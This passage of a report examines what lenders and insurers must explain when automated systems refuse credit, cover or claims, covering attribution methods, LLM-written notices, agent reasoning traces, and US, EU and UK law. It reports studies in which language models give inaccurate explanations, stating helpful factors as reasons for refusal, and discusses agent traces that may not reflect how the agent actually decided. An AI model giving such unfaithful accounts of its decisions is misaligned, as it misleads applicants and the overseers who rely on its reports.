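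In the worked example, two of these tests conflict over whether the notice should name time in the job or inquiries alongside debt. The "sufficiency" test keeps only the factors that the notice names and measures how much of the loss remains. Debt and time in the job produce 60 of the 80 lost points, while debt and inquiries produce 45, so naming time in the job scores better. The "comprehensiveness" test removes the named factors and measures how many points come back. Removing debt and inquiries restores 70 points, while removing debt and time in the job restores 65, so naming inquiries scores better on this test.

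Shanklin and colleagues then asked whether the purposes of an adverse action notice could settle such choices, using the Wells Fargo method as their case. Those purposes largely settle the choice of reference applicant. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and it should show the applicant where she fell short. Both points favour a reference close to the cutoff. The method permits this, but its published illustration used a far stronger applicant, with a predicted default risk of 1.6% when the lender would have accepted 25%. The 670 and 675 applicants show that closeness alone is not enough. An average over many people near the cutoff should be steadier than a single applicant, though the 32% figure suggests that it still depends on which people are included.

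They found no such answer for factors that work in combination. In their example, a short credit history and high card use together add 4 units of risk, but neither adds any without the other. Late payments add 3 units and inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method assigns 2 units to each half of the pair, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the card use would remove all 4 units, more than correcting either listed factor. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each alone can, like the one-fact counterfactual test, miss two problems when either is enough to cause the penalty, because correcting only one leaves the penalty in place.

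A lender therefore has to choose a method and defend the choice. It would be wise to choose before seeing any results, because a lender that chose afterwards could often find a method that left out a factor it didn't want to disclose.

### Language models that put a score into words

Lenders can use a language model only to explain decisions. A scoring model makes the decision, an attribution method ranks the factors, and the language model turns the ranking into readable prose. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, describe a typical version. It uses SHAP, a popular form of Shapley attribution that fills in the unchanged factors by averaging over many people instead of copying one reference applicant. The prompt contains the applicant's details, the averages for accepted applicants, the predicted risk, the cutoff and the three factors with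 the largest SHAP values. In one narrative, an applicant learned that the 48-month term she wanted was much longer than the average of about 18 months among approved applicants.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* describes the usual safeguards against a plausible but unfaithful narrative: giving the model only a few top factors, forbidding it to invent numbers and having it always choose the most probable next token. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) adds a second step that extracts each factor's rank, direction and value from the draft, compares them with the SHAP table and sends any errors back for correction. This step checks that the draft matches the table but does not test whether the table used a sensible comparison.

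*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) compared two roles for language models on credit models: working out the ranking and narrating it. It concluded that language models are best at narrating a ranking that someone can audit, and should not replace the method that produces it.

Upstart's *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices* describes a cautious commercial use of a language model. Upstart, a US company that runs AI credit models, adds up SHAP values within groups of related factors and ranks the groups. It also checks that the wording fits the applicant, because high balances usually count against people but low ones occasionally may, and it distinguishes poor savings from missing information about savings. The language model only drafts a message for each group of factors, in effect helping to write reason codes, and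 an employee reviews the draft before the company adopts it. This is the vendor's own description of a product it planned to roll out by the end of 2024, and it contains no figures on accuracy.

### How accurate and fair are the narratives?

Van den Bulck and colleagues tested five language models on 400 adverse decisions, 100 each from a credit dataset, an employment dataset and two education datasets. They checked whether each narrative had the correct values for the applicant, the correct direction for each factor (whether it helped or hurt) and the correct ranking of the factors. These are the results for credit.

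| Model | Values correct | Direction correct | Rank correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |

Errors of direction are the most serious for an adverse action notice. Across the four datasets, 86% of these errors presented a factor that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. In the credit data, for example, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour, but GPT-4o mini never described this counterintuitive effect correctly. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. The tested prompts included factors that had helped the applicant, and a lender could avoid many of these errors by giving the language model only the factors that counted against the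 applicant. The more expensive models were also much more accurate, and newer ones may do better.

GPT-4o mini correctly identified the most important factor for 90% of the men in the credit data but only 65% of the women, although the scoring model had not used sex. The gap arose because GPT-4o mini tended to put the checking account first for both groups, whatever its actual rank, and differences in the women's files made this wrong more often for them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant gap between men and women.

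More accurate models had a different problem when the prompt mentioned race. In narratives about law school admission, Claude Sonnet 4.6 assured 38% of non-white applicants, but only 12% of white ones, that characteristics such as race had played no part. The assurance took up part of the word limit, so non-white applicants received less explanation of the other factors. The assurances almost disappeared when the prompt left out race. But withholding such characteristics does not correct errors that arise from other facts, and in the employment data GPT-4o mini misstated more of women's details when the prompt omitted their sex. A lender therefore needs to test the narratives for bias even if it has already tested its scoring model.

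### When the language model makes the decision

Lenders disagree about which Shapley calculation to use, but a regulator could repeat any of them. When an AI agent makes the loan decision itself, much of what the calculation needs is missing.

A scoring model has a fixed list of inputs, and the lender can set each one to an approved applicant's value. An agent has no such list and reads whatever the lender's software and its own tool calls bring in, which may differ between applicants. Changing one fact can also change what else the agent reads. For example, an agent that finds no recent inquiries might never open the covering letter.

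Attribution is even harder with free text. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (Cheng, Wang and Ghose, 2026) points out that most attribution methods assume a table of predefined factors and cannot naturally handle text. The covering letter could count as one factor, as twenty sentences, or as a purpose, a tone and a standard of grammar, and each division would produce different Shapley values. The letter also has no obvious reference value. A lender can replace a debt ratio of 41% with the average for approved applicants, but there is no average letter. The lender could use the corrected letter from the counterfactual test, but only if it already suspected the errors.

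The outcome may vary as well. Cheng and colleagues warn that asking a model to speak as an underwriter and then to write to the applicant can change the decision along with the explanation. The lender would have to use refusal rates over many runs in place of a score, as in the counterfactual test. Three factors give eight combinations, so testing each 100 times would take 800 runs to explain one refusal. Ten factors would take 102,400. Even with 100 runs per combination, a refusal rate near 50% would have a standard error of five percentage points, so the lender could not reliably tell a factor that raised the rate by three points from one that raised it by six.

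## What must be explained about automated decisions in Europe?

While US credit law requires a lender to give a short, accurate list of factors, European law requires a firm to explain how it used someone's data to reach its decision. A reasoning trace at least looks like such an explanation. The main source of this duty is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers employers, insurers and phone companies as well as lenders. Suppose the lender in the loan case operates in the EU and the applicant asked for €12,000.

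### The GDPR's rules on automated decisions

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In the SCHUFA judgment (*OQ v Land Hessen*, 2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), read Article 22 as a ban that applies even if the person never invokes it.

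A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A lender would probably rely on the contract exception. It must then at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 also restricts decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. If the applicant's covering letter mentions that she changed jobs after an illness, the agent's input includes health data, and the lender may struggle to show that it did not base the refusal on that data.

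Articles 13, 14 and 15 require the lender, in almost identical words, to disclose that it uses automated decision-making and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Article 13 applies when the lender collects data from the applicant herself, and Article 14 when the data come from elsewhere, such as a credit bureau. Notices under these two articles normally go out before the agent has decided anything, so they can only describe the system in general. Article 15 gives the applicant a right of access, so she can request the information after a refusal. The lender normally has a month to reply.

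The right to an explanation of a particular decision appears only in Recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the regulation but are not binding by themselves. The recital would let people "obtain an explanation of the decision reached" and challenge it. Its examples of automated decisions include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Because Article 22 omits the words about an explanation, lawyers disagreed for years about whether the right existed.

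### Does a clerk's approval take the refusal outside Article 22?

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, gave it negative information about her. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined how it calculates scores. It refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets, and said that its customers made the decisions.

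The CJEU held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it affects the person legally or in a similarly significant way. A score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, people like OQ might get no explanation of the logic. The agency would not have to give one because it had not decided anything, and the lender generally would not have the information to do so.

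The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, the CJEU relied on this finding to determine whether a score could count as a decision. The judgment sets no percentage, so the answer could differ for a lender that often overrides the scores it receives.

A lender that uses an agent could have a clerk approve each refusal. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If the clerk receives the agent's recommendation with a trace summary, spends a minute on each file and overturns one refusal in 200, the recommendation appears to play the same "determining role" that the CJEU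 attributed to SCHUFA's scores.

The clerk may overturn few refusals because the agent is very accurate, so the low rate doesn't prove that the clerk fails to review the files. The lender would have to show that the clerk really reviews them, for example by mixing in deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many the clerk catches. A clerk who reads only the trace summary is likely to check the debt ratio and the employment date, find both correct, and never open the covering letter.

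The lender could object that SCHUFA involved three parties, and that no gap in legal protection arises when the same firm runs the agent and employs the clerk. The distinction is fair, but the Court based its conclusion on the wording of Article 22 and cited the gap as support. A recommendation that settles nearly every case affects the applicant just as much when it comes from inside the lender. If an outside company ran the agent and sold recommendations to lenders, it would be in much the same position as SCHUFA and could itself owe the applicant an explanation.

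### What the explanation must contain

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that CK was unhappy because her credit score was good. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment, or at least sufficient reasons why it could not. When CK tried to enforce that ruling, another court asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet had to do.

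On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that Article 15 of the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, so the old dispute about Recital 71 now matters much less. The Court first considered the word "meaningful", which has somewhat different senses in the GDPR's various language versions, and treated these senses as complementary. It then considered the GDPR's general requirement that information be clear and accessible. Finally, it reasoned that Article 15 is meant to let people express their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without knowing how the firm reached it.

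According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, the firm must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied". The description must let the person understand which of her data the firm used and how. According to the German blog datenschutz notizen, the information must relate to the individual case, and general principles are not enough.

A firm cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the process, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. To contest the result, CK would have had to work out from the formula which of her details had lowered it, or search a full list of steps for the few that mattered.

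The Court suggested that a firm could instead meet the duty by telling the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, but it did not require this. Such an explanation is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. A counterfactual alone might not show which data the firm used.

The words "actually applied" in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment suggest that the explanation must be true as well as clear. The judgment's heading lists "verification of the accuracy of the information provided" among its subjects. CK had good reason to care about accuracy, having been refused despite a good score.

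Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its logic was a trade secret. Austrian law generally excluded access to information that would endanger a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled out such blanket exclusions. A company that considers part of the explanation secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) advises companies to reduce the risk of having to disclose trade secrets by preparing a simple explanation that does not need the technical details.

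The judgment leaves a difficult question open for language models. Data Protection Report, a blog on data protection law, notes that it is unclear what a firm must provide when even a model's developers may not fully understand how it reached a decision. Counterfactual explanations for such a model may be expensive to produce and still be approximate. But the lender cannot count on an exemption. In SCHUFA, the Court objected to a result in which nobody could explain the logic, and exempting a lender that chose an agent it cannot explain would produce a similar result.

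### Would a trace be a sufficient explanation?

The table compares the two kinds of trace with what the applicant should be able to learn.

| What the applicant should learn | Raw trace | Trace summary |
|---|---|---|
| Which of her data the agent used | Only the data the agent wrote about, which may not include the letter | Possibly fewer, because the summarizer may drop details |
| How the agent actually used them | Only if the trace is faithful | Only if the trace is faithful and the summary keeps what mattered |
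| The explanation in a concise and intelligible form | Unlikely, because several pages of reasoning resemble an account of every step | Probably |
| How a change in her data would have affected the result | Not reliably, because any such remark is a prediction | Not reliably, for the same reason |

The raw trace does worst on the requirement to explain the case, even though it describes the case in detail. The CJEU rejected detailed descriptions of every step because people cannot easily use them. Some experimental evidence supports this view. Data Protection Report cites research by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in which people who received more information about an algorithm's inner workings showed worse judgement on average.

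A trace summary is easier to read than the full trace, but if it leaves out the covering letter and the lender sends it unchanged, the applicant will not know that the agent read the letter. The lender can use the log of tool calls and documents to add what is missing, but it still needs other evidence of how the agent used each item.

For the last row of the table, the lender has to rerun the application with different debt payments. Suppose the agent refuses it 95 times in 100 when debt payments take 41% of income, 60 times at 38%, 20 times at 35% and twice at 32%. The lender could then tell the applicant that it would almost certainly have approved the loan if her debt payments had been 32% of her income and nothing else had changed.

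This statement could be true and still mislead her. If correcting the language errors would also have sharply reduced refusals, as in the earlier counterfactual test, a lender that mentioned only the debt would have chosen the less embarrassing of two true counterfactuals. The duty to explain which data the lender used, and how, should prevent this, because a lender that mentions only the debt has not explained how the agent used her letter.

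A sufficient explanation would therefore list the data from the log, describe the main factors in a few sentences that the lender had checked with counterfactual tests, and state what change would have led to approval. The lender could use the trace to decide what to test, and might keep some of its wording in the final text.

### Can the applicant obtain the trace itself?

The applicant could also ask for a copy of the trace. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identifiable person. This right does not depend on whether the decision was automated, so it would apply even if a clerk had thoroughly reviewed the decision. Two CJEU judgments support different answers on whether the right covers a trace.

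In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked for the "minute", an internal document in which a case officer sets out an applicant's details and the legal analysis behind a proposed decision. The Court held that the details were personal data but that the legal analysis was not. The analysis was at most information about how the authority had applied the law to the applicant's situation. The applicant could not check it for accuracy as she could her date of birth. The authority could satisfy the right of access with a full and intelligible summary of the data, without handing over the document.

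The Dutch minute resembles a reasoning trace more closely than almost any other paper document does, so a lender that wants to keep its traces private would cite this case. The applicant would cite *Nowak* (2017), in which a trainee accountant in Ireland asked for his script after failing an exam. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both personal data. It read "any information" to include opinions and assessments if they relate to the person by their content, purpose or effect. The comments expressed the examiner's opinion of his performance and could affect his career.

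In the loan agent's trace, the statement that debt payments take 41% of the applicant's income is personal data under both judgments. A remark that her letter is poorly written assesses her work, much like an examiner's comment. A sentence that merely repeats the lender's policy is not about her. The dispute would concern sentences that apply the policy to her, such as "with this much debt and so new a job, she is too great a risk". The lender could call this analysis under *YS*, but under *Nowak* it is an assessment that affects her.

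*Nowak* seems the better guide, because the analysis in *YS* was an interpretation of the law, whereas the agent's sentence is a judgment about how likely a particular person is to repay. *Dun & Bradstreet* also supports this, since Arthur Cox concludes from it that a firm may have to provide personal data it generated itself, such as a credit profile.

Even so, the right covers the data, not necessarily the whole document. In a 2023 case about CRIF, another credit agency in Austria, the CJEU held that a person must receive a faithful and intelligible reproduction of her data, including extracts or entire documents if she needs them to exercise her rights. The lender might therefore have to hand over the passages about the applicant, but could seek to withhold trade secrets and information about other people.

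The Court also said in *Nowak* that the trainee could not use data protection law to change his wrong answers after the exam. But it accepted that an examiner's comments could be inaccurate if they did not correctly record the examiner's evaluation. By analogy, an applicant could argue that an unfaithful trace is inaccurate personal data because it does not correctly record why the agent refused her. She would need evidence from outside the trace, such as the results of a counterfactual test, and would have to persuade a court that the analogy holds for a machine.

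Many lenders would struggle to answer such requests because they hold the trace only in encrypted form. If the provider processes the data on the lender's behalf, the GDPR generally requires the provider to help the lender answer access requests. It is unclear whether this duty includes decrypting reasoning that the provider shows to no customer. In any case, a copy of the trace would not replace an explanation of the logic, which is covered by a separate right with its own standard of clarity.

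### Two German fines and the authorities' guidance

In May 2023 the Berlin data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 over an automated decision to refuse a credit card. The applicant had a good credit rating and a high regular income, so he asked why the bank had turned him down. The bank described its scoring process only in general terms and would not tell him why it considered him a poor risk. The authority required specific information about the data, the factors in the decision and the criteria for refusal in his case. It also held that a bank must tell customers refused this way the main grounds for refusal, which is close to the American duty to give principal reasons.

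The Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025. The company had used automated decisions to refuse credit cards to several customers with good credit ratings, and had not adequately answered them when they asked for the reasons.

Both authorities acted against firms that had explained too little. Neither case was about an explanation that was specific and plausible but false, which is the more likely failure with a reasoning trace. An applicant who receives vague phrases can see that something is missing and complain, as these customers did, but has no obvious reason to doubt two sensible sentences about debt and employment. The authority might discover that those sentences were false only if it asked the lender how it had checked them.

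The 2018 guidelines, which the CJEU drew on in Dun & Bradstreet, advise firms to find simple ways to explain the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it, but do not require them to disclose the algorithm. In their example, a lender tells the applicant that its score relies on the application form, how the applicant has managed accounts in the past, and public records such as insolvencies, and explains why these are relevant. The authorities wrote this with scoring models in mind. A general list of sources would not satisfy the Berlin authority or the CJEU, which later required firms to explain how they used the particular person's data. Such a list would be even less informative about an agent's decision, because an agent can read different documents in each case.

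### Consumer credit rules that cover partly automated decisions

A lender that keeps its refusals outside Article 22 by having a clerk review them may still owe an explanation under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive. Article 18 of the directive applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a human makes the decision. The directive required member states to apply national rules implementing it from 20 November 2026, and the exact duties depend on each country's rules.

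Article 18 entitles the consumer to human intervention, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She may also give her point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell her without delay if it rejects her application. If the assessment used automated processing, the lender must also tell her that, and inform her of her right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision. She therefore learns of these rights when she is rejected, without having to find Article 15 of the GDPR herself.

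*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* describes the Dun & Bradstreet judgment as relevant to these rules. Courts may well interpret "logic" in the directive the same way, although the CJEU has not decided this. If they do, sending the trace would satisfy the directive no better than it satisfies the GDPR.

The directive also bars the lender, and therefore its agent, from using sensitive data such as health information to assess creditworthiness, and from drawing on social networks for the assessment. An agent that can search the web might find the applicant's social media pages without anyone asking it to. A log of its searches would show this even if its reasoning trace covered only debt and employment.

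### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act creates its own right to an explanation in Article 86. The right applies when a firm bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. These systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud. The firm must give her a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This duty applies even if a clerk is involved, because the decision only needs to be based on the system's output.

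Whether Article 86 already applies is a matter of interpretation. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU then amended it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the amendments as a simplification that keeps the law's main provisions. The Council of the EU adopted them on 29 June, and they entered into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. They postpone the main rules on high-risk systems, including logging duties, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. They also change the date for Article 26(11), which requires firms to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system.

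Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the right it grants exists only for high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies credit-scoring systems as high-risk is among the postponed rules. A lender can argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that Article 86 therefore doesn't cover any of them yet. An applicant can reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list of high-risk uses, which already exists. The lender's argument seems somewhat stronger, because it avoids giving people a right that depends on a classification not yet in force.

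The dispute may matter little for consumer loans. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive provide much of it. Article 86 should be more useful in areas such as hiring, where an employer may follow an AI system's advice after a real human review. Data Protection Report reports that a national court has already asked the CJEU about the AI Act's right to an explanation.

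### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the right in Article 22 of the GDPR with a list of conditions under which firms may automate decisions. The change was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The first compromise in the Council dropped it, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, had opposed the proposal, arguing that it would weaken a key safeguard.

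By April the Council of the EU was considering a narrower amendment, described in *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), which would keep the prohibition with limited exemptions but clarify the contract exception. At present, an applicant can object that automation was not "necessary" for the contract because an employee could have decided. The Council's draft negotiating position of June, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would not stop a lender from automating a decision just because a human could also take it. If several automated methods were equally effective, the lender should use the least intrusive one.

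This amendment would affect when a lender may automate a refusal but would not change what it must explain afterwards. It could even increase the number of explanations lenders owe, because a lender that no longer needed a clerk to justify its process might remove the clerk, and its refusals would then clearly fall under Article 22.

Changes to the right of access could matter more to a rejected applicant. The Commission wanted to let firms refuse requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. A lender might have used this to refuse an applicant who wanted the reasoning trace for a discrimination claim. The Council of the EU's June draft instead requires the firm to show abusive intent. Its examples include provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation, and offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. But it also mentions requests intended "to adversely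 affect a judicial procedure", a vague phrase that lenders could try to invoke.

On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed their position, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations can begin only once Parliament has agreed its own. The privacy group noyb's *Ranking* analyses more than a thousand amendments proposed by members of Parliament. On 7 December, the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's talks had paused because its largest political group was divided. Until Parliament and the Council agree, the existing Article 22 remains in force.

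### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covers automated decisions, with new provisions that took effect in February 2026. Firms may now automate most significant decisions on the same legal grounds as other uses of personal data, with a few exceptions. The stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data.

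A decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. To judge whether involvement is meaningful, the firm must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. This raises much the same questions about the clerk as in the EU. The firm must give the person information about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks.

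The UK also retains the right of access to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. UK courts may take account of Dun & Bradstreet but do not have to follow it, because the CJEU decided the case after its rulings stopped binding them. A UK lender therefore has more room to argue that a general description of its system is enough, though such a description would hardly help an applicant contest a particular refusal.

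The most detailed official advice on what an explanation should contain is the guidance that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. It distinguishes explanations of how a firm designed and governs its system from explanations of a particular outcome. Its types of explanation include the rationale for a decision, the data behind it and the people responsible. A reasoning trace could help explain the rationale and the data if the lender had checked it, but the lender would have to identify the people responsible itself.

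## What must an insurer explain when it refuses cover or a claim?

Insurers make two kinds of adverse decision, and the law requires a different explanation for each. When an insurer refuses cover or raises its price, it is predicting what a customer will cost, much as a lender predicts whether an applicant will repay. When it refuses a claim, it is applying an existing contract, so anyone with a copy of the policy can check the stated reason against the wording.

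### When a credit report raises the premium

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an insurer to send a customer an adverse action notice if it uses a consumer report against them. For insurance, an adverse action includes refusing or cancelling cover, charging more for it and worsening its terms, but only in connection with underwriting, the process of deciding whom to insure and at what price. This part of the definition therefore does not include refusing a claim.

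A high price is harder to recognise than a refusal of cover because it must be compared with another price. The Supreme Court chose the comparison in *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), which combined cases against two car insurers, GEICO and Safeco. According to the opinion on FindLaw, GEICO had quoted a customer, Edo, the same premium it would have quoted if it had ignored his credit history. Safeco had offered two customers rates higher than its best rates without sending them notices.

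The Court held that a first quote can count as an increase. The customers wanted a notice for anyone who paid more than people with the best credit scores, but the Court asked whether the customer's rate "actually suffered" when the company considered the credit report (quoted by the law firm Bullivant). Edo's rate had not, so GEICO owed Edo no notice. Safeco had wrongly assumed that the law did not apply to first-time applicants, but the Court found that the company had not been reckless (Claims Journal, 2007).

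This legal test is counterfactual. Suppose an insurer's AI agent quotes a driver $1,900 a year. With everything else unchanged, it would quote her $1,600 if her credit report were neutral and $1,300 if it were excellent. The insurer owes her a notice because her quote is higher than it would be with a neutral report. A driver whose own report leads to a quote of $1,600 gets no notice, even though an excellent report would lower the quote to $1,300.

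The agent's reasoning trace cannot settle whether the insurer owes a notice, because the trace may not show how the agent actually reached its quote. The insurer has to produce quotes with and without the driver's credit report, and it must decide what it means for an agent to treat credit as neutral. A scoring formula can use a middling credit score, but an agent that receives no credit report may treat its absence as suspicious or look for other information about the driver.

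### State rules on reasons for refusing cover

In the federal notice, an insurer must tell a customer that a report counted against her, but it does not have to explain why it refused her. State law fills much of this gap. More than a dozen states have adopted some version of a model privacy act written by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators draft common rules. In California's version, an insurer that makes an adverse underwriting decision must either give the customer the specific reasons in writing or tell her that she can ask for them. If she asks within 90 business days, the insurer has 21 business days to supply the reasons and the items of information that support them.

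An agent's log of tool calls and documents would help with the second part of that answer, but the insurer would still have to test which items supported the decision.

Many states have a separate law on the use of credit information in home and car insurance, based on a model law from a national group of state legislators. The model law requires an insurer to describe up to four factors that primarily influenced an adverse action, and general phrases such as "poor credit history" are not enough. But it accepts the standard explanations that credit bureaus supply, so an insurer can comply by giving a phrase that its AI agent did not use in reaching its decision.

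Cancelling a policy before it expires is more tightly regulated. New York, for example, permits an insurer to cancel an established home or car policy only on listed grounds, which include unpaid premiums and fraud. If an AI agent proposes cancelling a home policy because the roof looks old in a satellite image, it must base the cancellation on one of those grounds, and the homeowner can check whether it did. There is no such list for declining a first application.

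New York also has the most specific guidance on AI in underwriting. Its Department of Financial Services adopted Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 on 11 July 2024. The circular extends a 2019 letter on life insurance to all insurers authorised in the state, but only for underwriting and pricing, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (2024). Insurers must document a three-step assessment before they use AI systems or outside data, according to Alston & Bird (2024). They check whether the system disproportionately harms a protected group, whether a legitimate rationale justifies the difference, and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

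Under the letter, an insurer that makes an adverse underwriting decision should also give details of the information behind it, including its source. The insurer cannot excuse a vague answer by pointing out that a vendor's algorithm is proprietary. If an insurer rents its model and holds the reasoning only in encrypted form, the Department would probably not accept "our provider does not show us the trace" either. The letter interprets existing New York law, so a court could read that law differently.

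### The duty to explain a refused claim

For claims, most states start from another NAIC model, the Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act. It requires insurers to promptly give "a reasonable and accurate explanation of the basis" for a denial (quoted in Claims Journal, 2011). As in the commentary to Regulation B, the word "accurate" rules out a reason that could have justified the refusal but did not lead to it.

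The states' versions differ in wording. California's requires a reasonable explanation of the basis in the policy that the insurer relied on, in relation to the facts or the applicable law. It omits the word "accurate", but an insurer can hardly meet this requirement by naming a basis it did not rely on. California's regulations also require the insurer to list every ground for the denial and the facts behind each, and to cite any exclusion it relies on and explain how that exclusion applies to the claim.

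A US lender can just name the factor behind a refusal, but a California insurer must also explain how that factor justifies it. An agent that has compared a policy with a repair report may already have written something close to that explanation in its reasoning trace.

Enforcement is weaker than the wording suggests. Under the model act, a violation must be flagrant and in conscious disregard of the law, or frequent enough to amount to a general business practice. Regulators, not policyholders, enforce the act. The California Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that individuals cannot sue under the state's version, but Texas allows such suits. In either state, a policyholder can sue for breach of the insurance contract, but she must prove that the policy covered her loss, whatever reason the denial letter gave.

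### A denied water-damage claim

Suppose a leaking dishwasher hose ruins a homeowner's kitchen floor, and she claims $18,400. Her policy covers sudden leaks, but exclusion 4(c) removes cover for damage from water that has seeped out for 14 days or more. The insurer's AI agent opens the policy, a plumber's report and her claims history, then refuses the claim. Its reasoning trace contains four steps.

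| Sentence in the trace | What to check it against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Exclusion 4(c) applies to seepage of 14 days or more." | The version of the policy in force when the damage occurred | Correct |
| "The plumber found rot under the dishwasher." | The plumber's report | Correct |
| "Rot means the leak lasted at least 14 days." | An independent expert, or evidence of when the leak began | Open to dispute |
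| "Nothing else in the policy restores cover." | The rest of the policy, including its endorsements (added pages that change its terms) | Wrong, because an endorsement covers leaks hidden from the homeowner |

The homeowner can find the mistake in the last row by reading her policy, without knowing how the agent works, whether its trace is faithful or even that an agent was involved. If the third step is litigated, US courts generally require the insurer to prove that the exclusion applies.

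The rejected borrower from the loan case cannot check the reason "debt payments take 41% of income" in the same way. She can check the figure, but no contract entitles her to a loan at 41%, so she has no terms to check the lender's conclusion against. The lender can set its own limit as long as it does not discriminate. The lender's stated reason is false only if her debt did not lead to the refusal, and she cannot prove that from any document she has.

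The policy cannot show what led the agent to refuse the claim either. Suppose there is no endorsement, an expert confirms that the leak lasted a month, and exclusion 4(c) plainly applies. The insurer reruns the claim 100 times as submitted and 100 times without the two earlier claims in the homeowner's history. The agent refuses it 92 times with the history and 30 times without. The exclusion was in the policy in both sets of runs, but the agent usually overlooked it or read it generously when the earlier claims were removed.

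In that case, the letter cites a valid exclusion and the insurer probably owes her nothing under the contract. But the letter does not explain why the insurer treated her differently from a neighbour with the same leak and no earlier claims. If the insurer had relied on her surname instead of her claims history, the same omission would hide discrimination. A regulator could look for this by comparing how often the insurer applies exclusion 4(c) to similar leaks, which a single policyholder cannot do.

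The comparison with the policy is also less decisive when the contract uses words that call for judgement. Many health claims depend on the phrase "medically necessary", which is less exact than a number such as fourteen days and leaves a reviewer almost as much discretion as a lender has.

### What an employer health plan must tell the patient

Most health plans that private US employers provide fall under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA). Section 503 of the Act requires a plan that denies a claim to give the specific reasons in writing, in language the member can understand, and to offer a full and fair review. A Labor Department regulation, 29 CFR 2560.503-1, also requires the denial notice to cite the plan provisions on which the denial is based, and to describe any further material the member could submit and why it is needed.

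The regulation adds two items for health plans. If the plan relied on an internal rule or guideline, it must include that rule or guideline or offer a free copy. If it refused the treatment as experimental or not medically necessary, it must explain the scientific or clinical judgment, applying the plan's terms to the patient's medical circumstances, or offer to do so free of charge.

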